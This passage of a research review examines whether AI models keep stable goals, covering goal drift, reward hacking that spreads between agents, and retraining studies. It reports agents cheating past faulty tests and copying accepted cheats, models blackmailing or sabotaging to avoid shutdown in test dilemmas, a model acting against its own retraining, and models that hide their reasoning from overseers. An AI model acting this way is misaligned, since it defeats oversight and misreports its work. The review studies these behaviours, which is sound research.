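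The models' broad priorities mostly stayed in the same order between settings, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would turn an exchange rate of ten lives to one into about 25 to one, or four to one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five models, gave significantly different answers in 33 of 60 comparisons between jobs, compared with 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest. Larger models may be more consistent within one setting and more variable between settings, but five models are too few to establish a trend.

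Some of this variation is sensible, since a person might also praise one country in a travel video and another in a school essay. Variation is harder to defend when the choice is about how many lives to save.

### Preferences that don't motivate

A ranking could be consistent and still have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first worked out how seven models ranked different outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

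Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an explicit plea for effort beat entries written without one in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models did have room to improve.

Despite this result, the models may still have values that affect their work. When the prize would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries produced when no prize was mentioned. The models may have learned to do every acceptable job to the same standard. Similarly, a conscientious translator might do equally good work for two harmless clients, even if she liked one more, and worse work for a criminal.

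Mazeika and colleagues measured preferences mainly by asking models to state them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results, and these described the models' later behavior much better than stated preferences did. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an agent protects its goal because it uses that goal to judge its actions, and consistent answers to a questionnaire don't establish that a model has such a goal.

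### Holding a goal through a long task

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions as a task goes on. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) measured it over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Every agent tested drifted to some extent, especially when messages urged it towards a competing goal.

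Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. The agent manages a fund in a simulated stock market, with instructions to make as much profit as possible, while news and messages press it to invest in companies with low emissions. The drift score at each step is

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

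where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A fund with $80 in profitable stocks and $20 in green ones scores 0.2.

The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal. The newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But several of them drifted much more when they took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had run for 30 steps, with the transcript of its decisions in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reason in writing before they answer generally resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal.

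Some of the measured drift is closer to inertia. In another test, the agent was instructed to cut emissions for 32 steps and then pursue profit. Many models responded to the switch by putting new money into profitable stocks, but didn't sell the green ones they already had. Suppose such an agent holds $100 in green stocks and puts its next $25 into profitable ones. Its score is 0.8, although its latest purchase followed the instructions exactly. Clearer instructions about selling old stocks reduced the drift in some models, most of all in GPT-5-mini.

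Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions halfway through, from profit to low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B was continuing the pattern in the transcript, as it did when it adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift. An agent protecting its own goal would not have adopted that drift.

Agents can also drift more readily in one direction than another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), a study of three models, reports that agents readily dropped instructions that opposed values such as security and privacy but resisted giving up the values themselves. Violations tended to become more common as the task went on. Such an agent departs from its instructed goal because its training gave it a stronger disposition. A defender of goal preservation could say that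 the trained value was the agent's real goal all along, much as an employee may refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

Agents can also break down during very long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These meltdowns weren't clearly related to how full the model's context was. Designers can't rely on an agent that breaks down this way to keep pursuing its goal, even though it hasn't adopted a new one.

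### Cheating that spreads between agents

Other agents' behaviour is also part of a model's context. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, testing whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Most used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get round the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it got its code past the faulty test, for example by making the program print the wrong answer that the test expected.

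When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When it was removed from the team instructions and agents had no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated.

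Seeing a teammate get away with cheating had a larger effect. The table shows how often agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the team's record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Training may explain this, but how models rank can depend on the setting. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

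Acceptance seems to work partly as permission. When Vaid added a line about an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate also worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record listed it as accepted.

Agents can also learn how to cheat from the record. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A constant goal of getting work accepted doesn't explain why so many agents copied rejected work. It does fit the effect of the acceptance sentence well, since agents with that goal would only have to learn what the system would accept, like Stigler and Becker's opera-goer, who learns to enjoy what he always wanted.

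Cheating could spread without any labels, though this depended heavily on the task. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Elster's test for whether someone has learned or only adjusted is whether their preference reverses when circumstances change back. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared with the old context, so by Elster's test these agents had adjusted to their team and learned little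 that lasted.

### What carries over from further training

Developers can change a model more permanently by training it again. However, the new behaviour may not carry over to situations that the training didn't include, and later training may remove it.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, each on different material. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional dilemmas from earlier tests, in which an AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

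| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best of the near-copies of the test and used about a twenty-eighth of the material, even though the AI giving the advice faced no dilemma itself. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate, broader check for misaligned behaviour. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*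 describes the values the company wants the model to have.

Training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem instead of solving it. Anthropic trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such near-copies, and the model then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

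Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. Earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 had behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then stopped acting as the character its safety training had shaped and fell back on depictions of AIs in its training data, including science fiction.

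Earlier training can also affect what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Models trained on different documents could then end up with different values after identical alignment training. Similarly, two children may draw different morals from the same story because their parents taught them different things.

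These favourable results come from particular tests, mostly with older models. Results at the same company are generally less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that most of the obvious training material worked badly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, warn that reinforcement learning can also introduce unexpected misalignment, for instance by teaching a model to deceive.

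Developers may also find it harder to tell whether training has worked. Lindsey reports that one recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers who read a model's reasoning to learn its objective will then have less reasoning to read.

The argument for goal preservation predicts that a capable agent would object to retraining. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by having models rank futures, including some in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models tended to rank such a future lower the more strongly they held the present preference. This fits the prediction, but the models were only answering questions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that models actively resist change. Some models, including Claude 3 Opus, have acted to stop developers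 from retraining their values. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) nevertheless rates Claude 3 Opus's values about as highly as a typical person's.

### Copies, resets and the designer's choice

Researchers can rerun an AI system from a point before it met a bad influence, which they can't do with a person. Vaid did this more than 16,000 times with gpt-5.6-luna, starting each agent from the same weights. Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of one model on different material and compared the results, which would be like raising the same child in several families. Developers can also keep an old version of a model and go back to it if they dislike the new one.

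Developers therefore partly decide how stable a model is. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an agent keeps its goal because it foresees what would happen if the goal changed. A released model keeps its dispositions from one month to the next because nobody edits its weights, and it would keep them even if it couldn't foresee anything, so its stability doesn't support their argument. Successful retraining also doesn't support Totschnig's view that an intelligent agent would revise its goals, since the developers chose the revision. The rare cases in which a model resists retraining are more relevant to the dispute than either ordinary stability or successful retraining.

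The human comparison is more useful for understanding how behaviour depends on context. Both people and models have learned dispositions that some situations bring out more than others. Vaid cites research showing that people, too, break rules more readily after seeing signs that others have. In Tzeng and Dignum's example, an honest employee who keeps quiet during a negotiation at a manager's request still values honesty. A model that cheats after seeing approval of cheating in its team's record may likewise have kept whatever disposition makes it follow the rule when it works alone. In both cases, behaviour in a single setting is poor evidence of whether a value has changed or how firm it is.

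The employee remembers the negotiation the next day, and after enough negotiations like it may stop caring about honesty, whereas the model starts again from the same weights unless its developers save what it did in a shared memory or train a later model on it. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting harm in those cases. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from their own experience for months or years, and such an agent would keep the effects of its lapses much as the employee does. Its developers could still restore an earlier copy, but they would lose everything useful it had learned since.
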